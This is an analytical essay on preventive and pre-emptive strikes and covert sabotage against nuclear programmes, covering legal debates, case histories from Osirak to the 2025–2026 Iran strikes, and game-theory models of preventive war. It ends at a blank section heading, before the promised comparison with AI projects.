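# Pre-emptive Strikes and Covert Sabotage Against Nuclear Programmes, and Whether the Lessons Apply to AI

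## What do prevention, pre-emption and covert action mean here?

Since the 1940s, governments that feared a rival's nuclear programme have tried to stop it by force as well as negotiation. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Malicious software wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, assassins killed Iranian scientists, and in June 2025 and again from February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran from the air. Specialists use the term counterproliferation for the use of force or covert action to stop or delay another state's weapons programme. Nonproliferation is the older and broader effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons through treaties, inspections and trade controls. In 2025 several writers on AI policy proposed that states restrain one another's most advanced AI projects by threatening similar sabotage, and the nuclear cases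 are the nearest precedent for this.

### Prevention and pre-emption

A pre-emptive strike is an attack meant to forestall an enemy attack that the striker believes to be imminent. A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a threat that may arise later, such as a rival's future bomb. The preventive attacker would rather fight now because it expects to be in a weaker position later. Keller and Mitchell (2020), in *Preemption, Prevention, Prevarication*, give an Israeli example of each. They call Israel's June 1967 strike on Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai desert a textbook case of pre-emption, although historians still argue over whether Egypt was about to attack. Their example of prevention is Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad. Iraq had no bomb at the time, and Israel attacked because the reactor might later help it build one.

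Officials often blur prevention and pre-emption, which can be useful to them. In its 2002 national security strategy, the George W. Bush administration promised to act "preemptively" even when the time and place of an enemy attack were uncertain. The next year it invaded Iraq, which Keller and Mitchell classify as a preventive war. They argue that swapping the terms let the administration give an offensive policy the legitimacy of self-defence. The strategist Colin Gray also held that the debates over "preemption" in those years were really about prevention, though he thought preventive war had a place in American strategy on rare occasions.

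The legal difference starts from the United Nations Charter, which bars states in Article 2(4) from threatening or using force against one another. The two exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence, a right that Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Read strictly, those words rule out any strike before the enemy's attack begins. Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame, takes this view in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*, arguing that even a pre-emptive strike is always unlawful without the Council's authority.

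Most lawyers allow a little more, within a limit taken from an incident in 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. In the correspondence that followed, the two governments agreed that a state that strikes first must show a necessity of self-defence that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation", and must use no more force than that necessity requires. Wilmshurst (2005), in *Principles of International Law on the Use of Force by States*, applied this test to modern threats after consulting a group of British-based lawyers and scholars. She concludes that a state may act against an imminent attack if no peaceful alternative is likely to work, but that "preventive defence" has no basis in law. She objects mainly that nobody can judge afterwards whether a preventive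 strike was lawful, because the threat it removed had never taken shape.

The line between pre-emption and prevention is blurred because "imminent" has two readings. D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, separates a temporal sense, in which the attack is on its way, from a contextual one, in which the defender has its last chance to avert the threat. Wilmshurst accepts part of the contextual reading, taking into account the gravity of the threatened attack and the likelihood of warning. Under a broad version of that reading, a strike on a half-finished weapons programme can look like self-defence. Israel and the United States seemed to argue this way in June 2025, and some lawyers agreed. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law*, for example, defends the Israeli strikes as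 a response to an imminent attack.

They were in the minority. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic, whom Middle East Eye quoted after those strikes, said that most international lawyers find the preventive use of force "legally untenable". In the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), Terry Gill, a professor of military law, argued that the contextual reading did not justify the 2025 campaign, because there was no agreement that Iran was close to a weapon and no open sign that it was preparing to launch one, and negotiations were still going on when the bombing began. Gill also rejected the idea that states have acquired a separate right to attack weapons programmes. After Osirak, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which condemned Israel for a "clear violation" of the Charter. Few governments protested over Syria in 2007, but Gill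 argued that silence does not create new law.

The case for the 2026 war was even weaker, as D'Alessandra found no public evidence of an imminent Iranian attack. In April, the US State Department answered such criticism by describing the campaign as the latest round of a conflict already under way. The Jewish Virtual Library reposted the statement as *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). Many governments reacted mildly or even with support, and Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* examines the gap between their reactions and the lawyers' broad consensus. The law alone has not held states back from preventive strikes.

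### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs a core of fissile material, whose atoms split in a self-sustaining chain reaction. The usual materials are enriched uranium and plutonium. In *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged that obtaining fissile material was the greatest single obstacle to building a weapon for most countries.

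Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the kind that splits easily, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Operators usually do this by feeding uranium in gas form through long chains of centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that each slightly separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Power reactors commonly run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while about 90 percent counts as weapons-grade.

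Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the lower percentages. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If we assume for simplicity that none of those 7 is lost, a plant must remove about 860 of the other 993 atoms to reach 5 percent. Going from 5 to 20 percent means removing about 105 more, from 20 to 60 percent about 23, and from 60 to 90 percent only about 4. A state that holds uranium at 60 percent, as Iran did by 2025, has therefore done nearly all the work needed to reach 90 percent.

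In the plutonium route, some of the uranium-238 in a reactor's fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Technicians then dissolve the used fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. According to *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, estimates that a first weapon takes 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

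For an attacker, the routes differ most in how exposed their facilities are. A reactor is a large, hot building that takes years to finish and is hard to hide from satellites. Both Osirak and the Syrian site were reactors. Centrifuges can sit in an ordinary-looking hall or under a mountain. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (2004), an American research group, warned that modern centrifuges need far less space and energy than older enrichment methods. It also warned that small secret enrichment and reprocessing plants had become much easier to build than experts had assumed 25 years earlier.

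A state can also convert a declared civilian plant to weapons production. Goldston, Walker and Glaser calculated that one unit of a commercial centrifuge plant, with an eighth of the plant's capacity, could be reconfigured to produce enough material for 17 bombs a month if the rest of the plant supplied the feed. They added that unattended instruments could detect the change quickly.

The remaining work, which specialists call weaponisation, leaves fewer traces. Engineers have to design a device and test its parts. Typically, the device uses conventional explosives to squeeze the core until it detonates. Much of this work can be done in ordinary-looking workshops and laboratories, and a good deal of it depends on knowledge in people's heads.

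Breakout time covers only the first part of this process. It is the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was meant to keep breakout time at Iran's declared plants to a year or more for at least a decade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. By 2025 US Strategic Command put breakout time at under a week, down from an earlier estimate of 10 to 15 days, according to Army Recognition's *US intelligence says Iran could produce enough uranium for one nuclear bomb*.

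A state that could produce enough material for a bomb in a week would still need much longer to build the bomb. *Steps to Weaponization* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, estimated that Iran might need about six months for a crude device, and a warhead that fits on a missile takes longer. Being able to build a bomb does not mean a state has decided to build one. In 2025 US intelligence assessed that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service. The time estimate also depends on the scenario. Levite and Dalton distinguish an open dash from a "sneak-out", in which the state works in secret and probably more slowly.

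### What inspectors can see

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them and to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. A member may withdraw with three months' notice. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

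Under safeguards, inspectors visit the sites a state has declared, measure the nuclear material there, and install seals and cameras to check that none has gone missing. They also try to find out whether the declaration is complete, which is much harder. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with exceptional powers uncovered an Iraqi enrichment programme that routine safeguards had missed, and the IAEA later drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives it wider access. Inspectors can also take swabs and air samples. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1995 that such sampling greatly improves the chance of detecting secret work at known sites and, to a lesser extent, of finding unknown sites.

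Two gaps remain even when a state cooperates. The IAEA's remit covers nuclear material and the activities around it, and Levite and Dalton point out that no international body has a mandate to assess warhead design or missiles. The treaty also does not define what it means to "manufacture" a weapon. A state can therefore stockpile material and acquire most of the skills it needs while meeting its obligations, as the treaty's negotiators understood at the time.

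Attacks can widen these gaps, because an attacker that destroys a plant may also lose its best source of information about what the other side does next. Iraq had accepted safeguards on Osirak, and the IAEA had testified that they were working, so the Security Council called the 1981 raid a serious threat to the whole safeguards system. After the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran, according to the website Legis1's summary of Congressional Research Service findings.

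### The tools short of open war

In *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation*, Horschig calls the options between diplomacy and war a third option. Much of it is covert action, meaning operations whose sponsor intends to hide its role or be able to deny it. Much of that covert action is sabotage, which is deliberate damage to equipment, supplies, software or data by physical or digital means. The tools run roughly from least to most visible.

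Export controls involve no force. Governments forbid their companies to sell items such as the special steel and carbon fibre used in centrifuges. The rules are public, but a refused licence rarely makes the news. Tampering with supplies goes a step further. An intelligence service lets the purchase go through, but first alters the part so that it will fail in use. In cyber sabotage, the attacker corrupts the software that runs the machines, and the victim may at first mistake the damage for an ordinary malfunction. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges in Iran.

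Killings are harder to mistake for accidents, though the sponsor can still say nothing. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, often called the father of Iran's weapons project, died in a 2020 attack widely attributed to Israel. Explosions and drone strikes at nuclear and missile sites show up in satellite images, but who carried them out may stay in doubt for years. The most open actions are air strikes that the attacker announces, as Israel did in 1981 and Israel and the United States did in 2025.

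How visible an attack is depends on the victim as well as the attacker. Israel kept quiet about its 2007 bombing of a reactor in Syria, and the Syrian government, which had never reported the reactor to the IAEA, mostly kept quiet too. As a result, the bombing drew less public protest than some killings of individual scientists.

### Latency, hedging and the problem with threats

A state has nuclear latency if it could build nuclear weapons but has not done so. A threshold state could build a bomb soon after deciding to, within roughly three to six months by Levite and Dalton's definition. Hedging is the policy of deliberately keeping the weapons option open without building the weapon. Levite and Dalton reserve "latency" for capacity that a state has built up without intending to hedge, but many other writers use the wider sense given here. Outsiders can measure a state's capacity far better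 than its intentions, so a rival may see little difference between a state that is hedging and one that is racing for a bomb.

That uncertainty matters because every tool described above also works as a threat. A government that threatens to destroy a programme hopes the other side will give it up. But leaders who believe the threat may decide they are safer with a finished bomb, and Horschig warns that attacks can push states with security fears towards a nuclear deterrent. The government that made the threat can foresee this, and may want to strike before its rival can speed up its work.

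Something similar happened among allies in 2026, when Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, explained the timing of the American attack on Iran by saying that Israel was about to strike anyway and that Iran would then retaliate against American forces. Eliav Lieblich examined this reasoning in Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran*. Rubio later retracted the claim, as D'Alessandra notes, but on his first account the expectation of one attack was a reason to launch another. The same logic can apply between enemies, where a threat meant to stop a nuclear programme may give either side a reason to act sooner.

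## Why would a state attack a nuclear programme instead of bargaining over it?

War kills people and destroys wealth that the two sides could have shared, so almost any war leaves both worse off than some settlement they could have reached beforehand. Theorists ask why states fail to reach that settlement. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gave two answers that have shaped most later work. One is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and a reason to bluff. The other is that a state that will be stronger later cannot bind itself to keep today's terms, even when both sides know all they need to know. Fearon argued that preventive war results from this second problem, called the commitment problem.

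### A promise that cannot bind

A model with two periods, now and later, shows the problem. In each period, states A and B divide a prize worth 1, such as territory or regional influence. A is stronger, but B is building a bomb. A would win a war now with probability p, and a war later, against a nuclear-armed B, with a smaller probability p′. The winner of a war now takes the prize in both periods, worth 2 in total, and each side suffers its own losses from the fighting whatever the result.

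If A attacks now, it can expect 2p minus its war costs. If it waits, it will have to bargain with a nuclear-armed B. If A makes the offers, it will leave B just enough to keep B from fighting, which is B's chance of winning (1 − p′) minus B's war costs. A keeps the rest, p′ plus B's war costs. In the present period A can take at most the whole prize, worth 1, and B will accept nothing now because it expects to do well later. Peace is therefore worth 1 + p′ plus B's war costs to A, so A attacks when 2p − 1 − p′ is greater than the two sides' combined war costs.

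Suppose A's chances are p = 0.9 now and would fall to p′ = 0.4 once B has the bomb, and that war costs total 0.3. Then 2p − 1 − p′ is 0.4, which exceeds the costs, so A attacks. If the bomb would reduce A's chances only to p′ = 0.6, the result is 0.2, which is less than the costs, so A lets B have the bomb. With these values of p and the war costs, A attacks if p′ is below 0.5.

The attack is still a waste. If each side loses 0.15 by fighting, a war now gives A 1.65 and B 0.05, and the remaining 0.3 is lost. Both would do better under a settlement that gave A the whole prize now and 0.7 of it later, which would be worth 1.7 to A and 0.3 to B. But once B has the bomb, it can expect 0.45 from a war (0.6 minus 0.15), and it will no longer settle for 0.3. B may promise today to accept 0.3, and may even mean it, but A knows that no court or police force exists to hold B to the promise.

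A's decision depends heavily on who makes the later offers. If a nuclear-armed B made them, it could leave A with only p′ minus A's war costs, so A would attack now whenever 2p − 1 − p′ was above zero. In that case, A would attack even when p′ is 0.6.

Fearon's own model has no last period, and the rising state makes the demands. The rising state's chance of winning is r before the shift and r′ after it, and the declining state's war costs are c. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight states give the next period relative to this one. The declining state attacks if δr′ − r is greater than c(1 − δ)². The right-hand side is close to zero when states are patient. With δ = 0.95, war costs as large as a whole period's prize make it only 0.0025, because the state bears those costs once but gains from the war in every later period.

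That makes preventive war look too easy. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) instead assumes that war permanently destroys a fixed fraction of what the two sides are fighting over. Patient states then fight if the shift in the probability of winning, multiplied by the fraction that survives, exceeds the fraction destroyed. If war would destroy a fifth, they fight only if the bomb would shift that probability by more than 25 percentage points.

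Powell also found a more general condition for this result. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts within one period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side gets what it could secure by fighting. The speed of the shift therefore matters as much as its size. A state that grows stronger over decades can make concessions along the way to keep its rival from attacking, but a state that is months from a bomb has little time to do so.

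A first bomb may not change the odds that much. The political scientist John Mueller, whom Fuhrmann quotes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, holds that the spread of nuclear weapons has had "remarkably limited, perhaps even imperceptible, consequences". If he is right, p′ is close to p and the case for attacking fails. But a government has to act on its own estimate of p′, and a frightened government may underestimate it.

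In Fearon's model, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. His example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody would have believed it. Fearon thought this preventive motive only made Berlin readier to risk war and did not cause the war by itself.

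The nuclear cases fit this part of his account less well. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Iraq would have built several bombs and that "this country and this people would have been lost". His statement expresses a fear of attack, whatever else was behind the decision. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) allows for such fears by letting either side acquire a new weapon at a time neither can predict. In this model, states are more likely to fight a preventive war when they expect a war later anyway. Powell adds a motive that does not involve broken promises. Maintaining the forces to deter a rival indefinitely may cost more than fighting one war to remove the threat.

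The commitment problem has a possible solution. Fearon noted that a rising state may want to give up some of its new strength, because doing so can prevent an attack. For a nuclear programme, this would mean handing over material or dismantling centrifuges in front of inspectors. In a later theory of such deals, Bas and Coe argue that the two sides can agree only where a damaging conflict would otherwise follow. They expect deals early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when a bomb seems near. Late deals have to offer the state more, so a state that expects one has a reason to reject an early offer and keep building.

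### Why such wars are rare

This reasoning implies that a state should attack any rival whose bomb would shift power far enough, but few states have done so. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities or materials in states without nuclear weapons. Most came during wars that had begun for other reasons, including the Second World War, the Iran-Iraq War and the 1991 Gulf War.

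The simplest explanation is that B knows a visible programme will bring an attack and does not start one, so A has nothing to attack. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models this idea. B decides whether to invest in a weapon, and A then receives a signal that may or may not reveal the investment. B does not invest if it would gain less from the weapon than the programme costs. A tolerates the bomb if B's gain is smaller than what a preventive war would destroy. When the gain is larger than both, B does not invest if its gain, multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, is no more than the cost of the programme. If the bomb is worth 10 to B and the programme costs 2, an 80 percent chance of detection is enough to deter B.

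When detection is poorer, B is tempted to build in secret, and A can no longer treat a lack of evidence as proof that B isn't building. Neither side can then settle on a fixed policy, because B would build if A never attacked without proof, but if A always attacked, B would gain nothing by building and A would be going to war with a state that had no programme. Game Theory 101's *Covert Nuclear Programs* compares the situation to a penalty kick, where the kicker and the goalkeeper each try to guess what the other will do. In equilibrium, B sometimes builds and A sometimes attacks without proof, so some attacks fall on a state that has no programme. Debs and Monteiro prove that better information reduces both the chance of preventive war and the share of such wars that are mistaken.

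Their example is the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, although the State Department's analysts dissented. After the invasion the Iraq Survey Group, the team that searched the country for banned weapons, concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. Saddam Hussein had obstructed inspectors for years, partly because he did not want Iran to see how weak Iraq had become, so the United States had little reason to believe him when he told the truth about the nuclear programme.

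Debs and Monteiro's model fits the Iraq case imperfectly. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, and in early March 2003 the head of the IAEA reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. In the model, such information should make war less likely, but the invasion began within two weeks. Either the Bush administration distrusted the inspectors or it had reasons for war that no inspection could have removed, and historians have found support for both explanations.

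### Watching and waiting

In other cases the observer knew that a programme existed but, as Bas and Coe point out, was unsure how far the work had got. The United States knew about the Soviet bomb project long before the first Soviet test in 1949, and Egypt knew about Israel's project. Bas and Coe argue that President Harry Truman left the Soviet programme alone partly because his government expected it to take much longer than it did.

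*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models this uncertainty about progress. B's programme passes through an early stage and a late stage, each of random length. In every period, A may learn which stage B has reached. If A learns that B is in the late stage, it attacks at once. If A learns that B is still in the early stage, its suspicion falls back to zero. If A learns nothing, its suspicion grows, and after enough periods without news it may attack without proof.

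In this model, B always invests if no deal is on offer. A prefers to wait while it believes the programme is in its early stage, so B runs little immediate risk by starting one. The threat of attack that deters B in Debs and Monteiro's model is much weaker here, because A would rather not attack until late in the programme.

Bas and Coe give a formula for A's suspicion. Suppose that B has a 20 percent chance each year of getting through the early stage and a 10 percent chance of getting through the late one. A should then put the chance that B has reached the late stage at 18 percent after one year of silence, 43 percent after three and 59 percent after five. If A attacks after five years, there is a 41 percent chance that B is still in the early stage. Bas and Coe call an attack at that stage a mistaken war, although B, unlike Iraq in 2003, does have a programme. The opposite misfortune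 for A is surprise proliferation, in which B gets through the late stage before A notices that B has reached it.

A longer silence does not always make A more suspicious. If the late stage is easier than the early one, a programme that had reached it would probably have produced a bomb by now, and A would have heard. With a 10 percent chance of passing the early stage and a 30 percent chance of passing the late one, A's suspicion that the programme has reached the late stage levels off at about 26 percent. If A needs to be more certain than that before attacking, it will never attack on suspicion alone.

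A waits less if the bomb would shift power further or if war would be less damaging. Better monitoring generally makes mistaken wars rarer, since A is less likely to go for years without news. But it can also help B get a bomb, because each sighting of an early-stage programme persuades A to hold off, which gives B more time. For example, with the 20 and 10 percent chances used above, suppose A attacks after a single year without news. B gets a bomb 2 percent of the time if A never gets news, but 3.3 percent of the time if A has a 50 percent chance of news each year. If A attacks only on proof, better monitoring does reduce B's chance of a bomb, from 18 to 12 percent when the chance of news rises from 50 to 80 percent.

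Slowing the programme down can also backfire. A small delay lowers B's chance of getting the bomb before A acts, but a large one generally makes A willing to wait longer. In the paper's simulations, this extra waiting usually outweighs the delay, so B becomes more likely to succeed. The result depends on A waiting longer when the programme slows, so it would not apply to a government that used the extra time to plan a strike or negotiate.

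### When a strike is worth its cost

These models treat an attack as a war that ends the dispute. Most real strikes on nuclear sites have been smaller, so a government planning one has to ask how much it would achieve. As a rough rule, a strike is worthwhile if q × d × L is greater than C. Here q is the chance that the other state will get a bomb if left alone, L is the loss the attacker would suffer from that bomb, and d is the share of that loss that a strike would avert by destroying or delaying the programme. C is what the attacker would lose by striking, including through retaliation and diplomatic damage.

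Suppose L is 100, d is 0.5 and C is 20. A strike then averts a loss of 50 if a bomb was coming, so it is worthwhile once q is above 0.4. A government that strikes just above this threshold is acting sensibly by its own estimates, but should expect that nearly six times in ten there would have been no bomb. Some mistaken strikes will therefore happen even if leaders calculate well and intelligence officers are honest about their doubts.

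The threshold is very sensitive to d. If the other state responds by moving its equipment underground and working harder, and d falls to 0.2, a strike can avert at most 20. That equals the strike's cost, C, only when the bomb is certain, so the strike never produces a net gain. Sabotage changes the calculation because it usually lowers C as well as d.

Differences in d help explain why Israel struck Iraq and Syria long before it struck Iran. Fuhrmann observes that the Iraqi and Syrian programmes each depended on a single site. For Iran, he listed six sites that an attacker would probably need to destroy, including two enrichment plants and a heavy-water plant. Weak states may have no effective strike available. Zambia, for example, might have feared a South African bomb in the 1970s, but it could have done little to prevent one.

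L depends on who is building the bomb. The United States did not consider bombing Britain's nuclear facilities in the early 1950s, and Israel did not attack Algeria's. Algeria had poor relations with Israel, but the two had never fought a major war. An attacker that fears annihilation may set L so high that even a small q is enough. If L is 1,000 and the other numbers are unchanged, the threshold drops from 40 percent to 4 percent. Most of the argument over a particular strike can therefore be about how bad leaders think the worst case would be, which intelligence about centrifuges cannot settle.

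Fear of the consequences has stopped several attacks. The United States considered bombing China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, but decided against it partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe. Indian leaders planned a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but held back because they feared international condemnation. When Israel asked George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor in 2007, he was sure that the air force could destroy it, but he refused because he expected "severe blowback".

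### Who attacks, and when

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps tested ideas like these on every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states are more likely to attack or seriously consider attacking when the other country's bomb would be a severe threat to them. Fuhrmann names two main sources of that threat: a history of violent conflict between the two states, and a highly authoritarian government in the state building the bomb. In his survey, every attack on a state without nuclear weapons was against a non-democracy, although democracies such as Australia, Britain, France and India also considered building a bomb or built one.

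The link with violent conflict is statistically strong, with an estimated coefficient of 2.845 and a standard error of 1.006. Chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about once in 200 tries. Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code in 2020 and got the same figure. That rules out a calculation error, but a different choice of cases or variables might still change the result.

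In the 2009 working paper that preceded the article, Fuhrmann and Kreps also reported that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor concern about international condemnation deters states from attacking. This is hard to reconcile with the American and Indian decisions to hold back. Part of the explanation may be that the data include attacks that leaders seriously considered as well as those they carried out. A government that plans a raid and then abandons it out of fear is still counted as having seriously considered one, so the effect of that fear is easy to miss.

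Bas and Coe reached a different result by asking how close each programme seemed to a bomb. They counted a programme as near success if the early end of the intelligence estimate's most likely range put a bomb four years away or less. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, they found that in peacetime, attacks followed in about 6 percent of the cases near success and 1.9 percent of the others, and that serious consideration of an attack was more than 14 times as likely when a bomb seemed near.

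The two studies differ partly because they explain different things. A history of war between two countries changes slowly, so it can help identify which programmes a state will find intolerable, but it is little help in predicting the year the state will act. Estimates of a programme's progress change from year to year and are better suited to explaining the timing. Fuhrmann and Kreps mostly measured L in the decision rule, and Bas and Coe measured something close to q.

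The choice of cases matters too. Fuhrmann and Kreps included attacks made during wars, when the attacker already bears most of the losses and risks of fighting and may bomb a reactor along with power stations and factories. Bas and Coe started from the same data but added the 2003 invasion of Iraq and Israel's 2007 strike on Syria. They left out the American and British strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998, which they saw as punishment for defying the Gulf War settlement. They also dropped Pakistan's plan to attack Indian facilities in 1984, because Pakistan meant it as retaliation. Attacks of these kinds have more to do with hostility than with how close the target is to a bomb, so removing them makes the effect of closeness easier to detect.

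Bas and Coe's result is firmer for whether states consider attacking than for whether they attack, because there have been so few peacetime strikes that one or two more would noticeably change the percentages. Their measure of closeness also relies mainly on American estimates, even where another country was the likely attacker. Their main source did not cover nine of the programmes, so they filled those gaps from other histories or by assumption.

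Israel's strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, the two best-known in peacetime, go against the pattern. Bas and Coe classify both countries as far from a bomb at the time, since neither had finished the reactor it would have needed to make plutonium. If Israel had waited for better evidence, it would have had to bomb a reactor full of radioactive fuel.

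## Can a threat against a nuclear programme lead someone to strike first?

A threat against a nuclear programme can start a war in three ways. The threatened state may attack first to save its programme. The state that made the threat may attack because it will soon be unable to. Or an ally of the threatening state may lose patience and attack alone, perhaps expecting that state to follow.

### Striking first to protect a programme

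Suppose an armed householder meets an armed burglar in the dark. Both would rather the burglar left. But the householder may shoot because he fears that the burglar will, and the burglar, who can guess this, has a reason to shoot sooner. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether such fears can reinforce each other until two calculating people shoot, although neither wanted to.

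Schelling's answer, which he repeats in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), starts from a simple game. Peace is worth 1 to each side. A surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and if both attack at once, each gets 0. Two sides that trusted each other would choose peace. Schelling then gives each side a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or a mistake, and assumes that both sides know these chances.

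If each chance is 20 percent, a side that means to hold back can expect 0.64 and a side that attacks can expect 0.4, so both hold back. At 80 percent, these values fall to 0.04 and 0.1, so both attack. The tipping point in this example is 50 percent. In general, it is 1 minus the value of a successful surprise attack, so peace is more fragile when that value is high. If the value were 0.9, any chance above 10 percent would lead both sides to attack.

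When both sides' chances are below the tipping point, each can see that the other has no good reason to attack, so fear does not build on itself. If even one side's chance is above it, both attack. Schelling found no intermediate outcome, as long as both sides know the risks and calculate correctly.

Fear builds on itself when people respond to danger by getting jumpier. Schelling showed that a sensible government can behave this way too if its warning system is imperfect. Its radar operators may mistake seagulls for bombers, or miss real bombers because they look like seagulls. When the government thinks an attack is more likely, it demands less evidence before responding, and so runs a greater risk of attacking on a false alarm. Its rival notices this and starts to demand less evidence too.

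How far the risk of a mistaken attack rises depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake is 2 percent plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances then settle at 4 percent. If each side instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, both settle at 20 percent, and if each adds all of it, both keep rising.

A nuclear site can give a threatened state more reason to strike first, because a reactor can't be moved and the surest way to defend it may be to destroy the enemy's bombers on the ground. Few threatened states have been strong enough to try. Israel was in 1967, when its own nuclear programme was in danger, but Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 had no such option against the Israeli air force.

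### Dimona in 1967

Israel's programme centred on a reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert. *Crossing the Threshold*, by the historian Avner Cohen, draws partly on Ami Gluska's work in Israeli military archives to describe the army's worries about the reactor. Intelligence officers did not think Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could carry out his public threats of preventive war, but they took the possibility of a limited air raid on Dimona seriously. They also feared that few governments would object to one. In 1965 the chief of staff, Yitzhak Rabin, warned that if Israel went to war over such a raid, it might face "an ultimatum from the entire world".

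In May 1967 Nasser massed troops in the Sinai. On 17 and 26 May, reconnaissance aircraft flew high over Dimona, and Israeli fighters could not intercept them. Cohen writes that the flights dramatically affected how Israeli leaders saw the crisis. He adds that Egypt may have come very close to bombing Dimona on 26 or 27 May, before Nasser cancelled the attack at a few hours' notice. On 5 June Israel struck first and destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground.

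Elbahtimy (2018), however, worked mostly from Egyptian sources and concluded in *Missing the mark* that Dimona played only a marginal part in Egypt's path to war, which he attributes to miscalculation. This conflicts with Fuhrmann, who counts 1967 among the occasions when a state planned to destroy a rival's nuclear facility. Both could be right, since an air force can plan to bomb a reactor even if its government is going to war mainly for other reasons. But anyone counting cases of preventive attack has to decide whether to include such plans.

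If Elbahtimy is right, Israeli leaders feared an attack that mattered much less to Egypt than they supposed. That fits Schelling's account of nervousness and imperfect warning better than his game with known risks. Israeli officers could see the aircraft overhead but did not know what Nasser intended, and they had good reason to read the flights as preparation for a raid. The historians Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez have proposed a third reading, in which the aircraft were Soviet and Moscow provoked the crisis to destroy Dimona. The evidence is circumstantial, and Elbahtimy, in *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War*, reports Egyptian sources suggesting that the war surprised Moscow.

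It is harder to establish how much fear for Dimona contributed to Israel's decision. Cohen told The Jerusalem Post, in *Was the Six Day War fought in part over Israel's nuclear program?*, that the war may have been partly about the reactor. He makes a good case that this fear helps explain why Israeli leaders took the Egyptian move into the Sinai so seriously. But Egypt had also closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and Israel could not keep its reservists mobilised for long. Those would have been strong reasons for war even without Dimona, and nothing Cohen cites shows that the cabinet would have waited if it had not feared for the reactor.

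Fear for the reactor had also made Israel more cautious. In late 1966 Rabin used the danger to Dimona as an argument for limiting military action against Syria. A few months later, when war seemed close, that fear no longer held Israel back. The crisis also pushed the nuclear programme forward. Cohen found that Israeli teams hurriedly assembled their components into crude but usable devices, and that officers drew up a plan to set one off over an empty area as a demonstration. He believes that Prime Minister Levi Eshkol had still been undecided about going that far, and that without the war Israel might have signed the NPT.

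### Striking before the chance is gone

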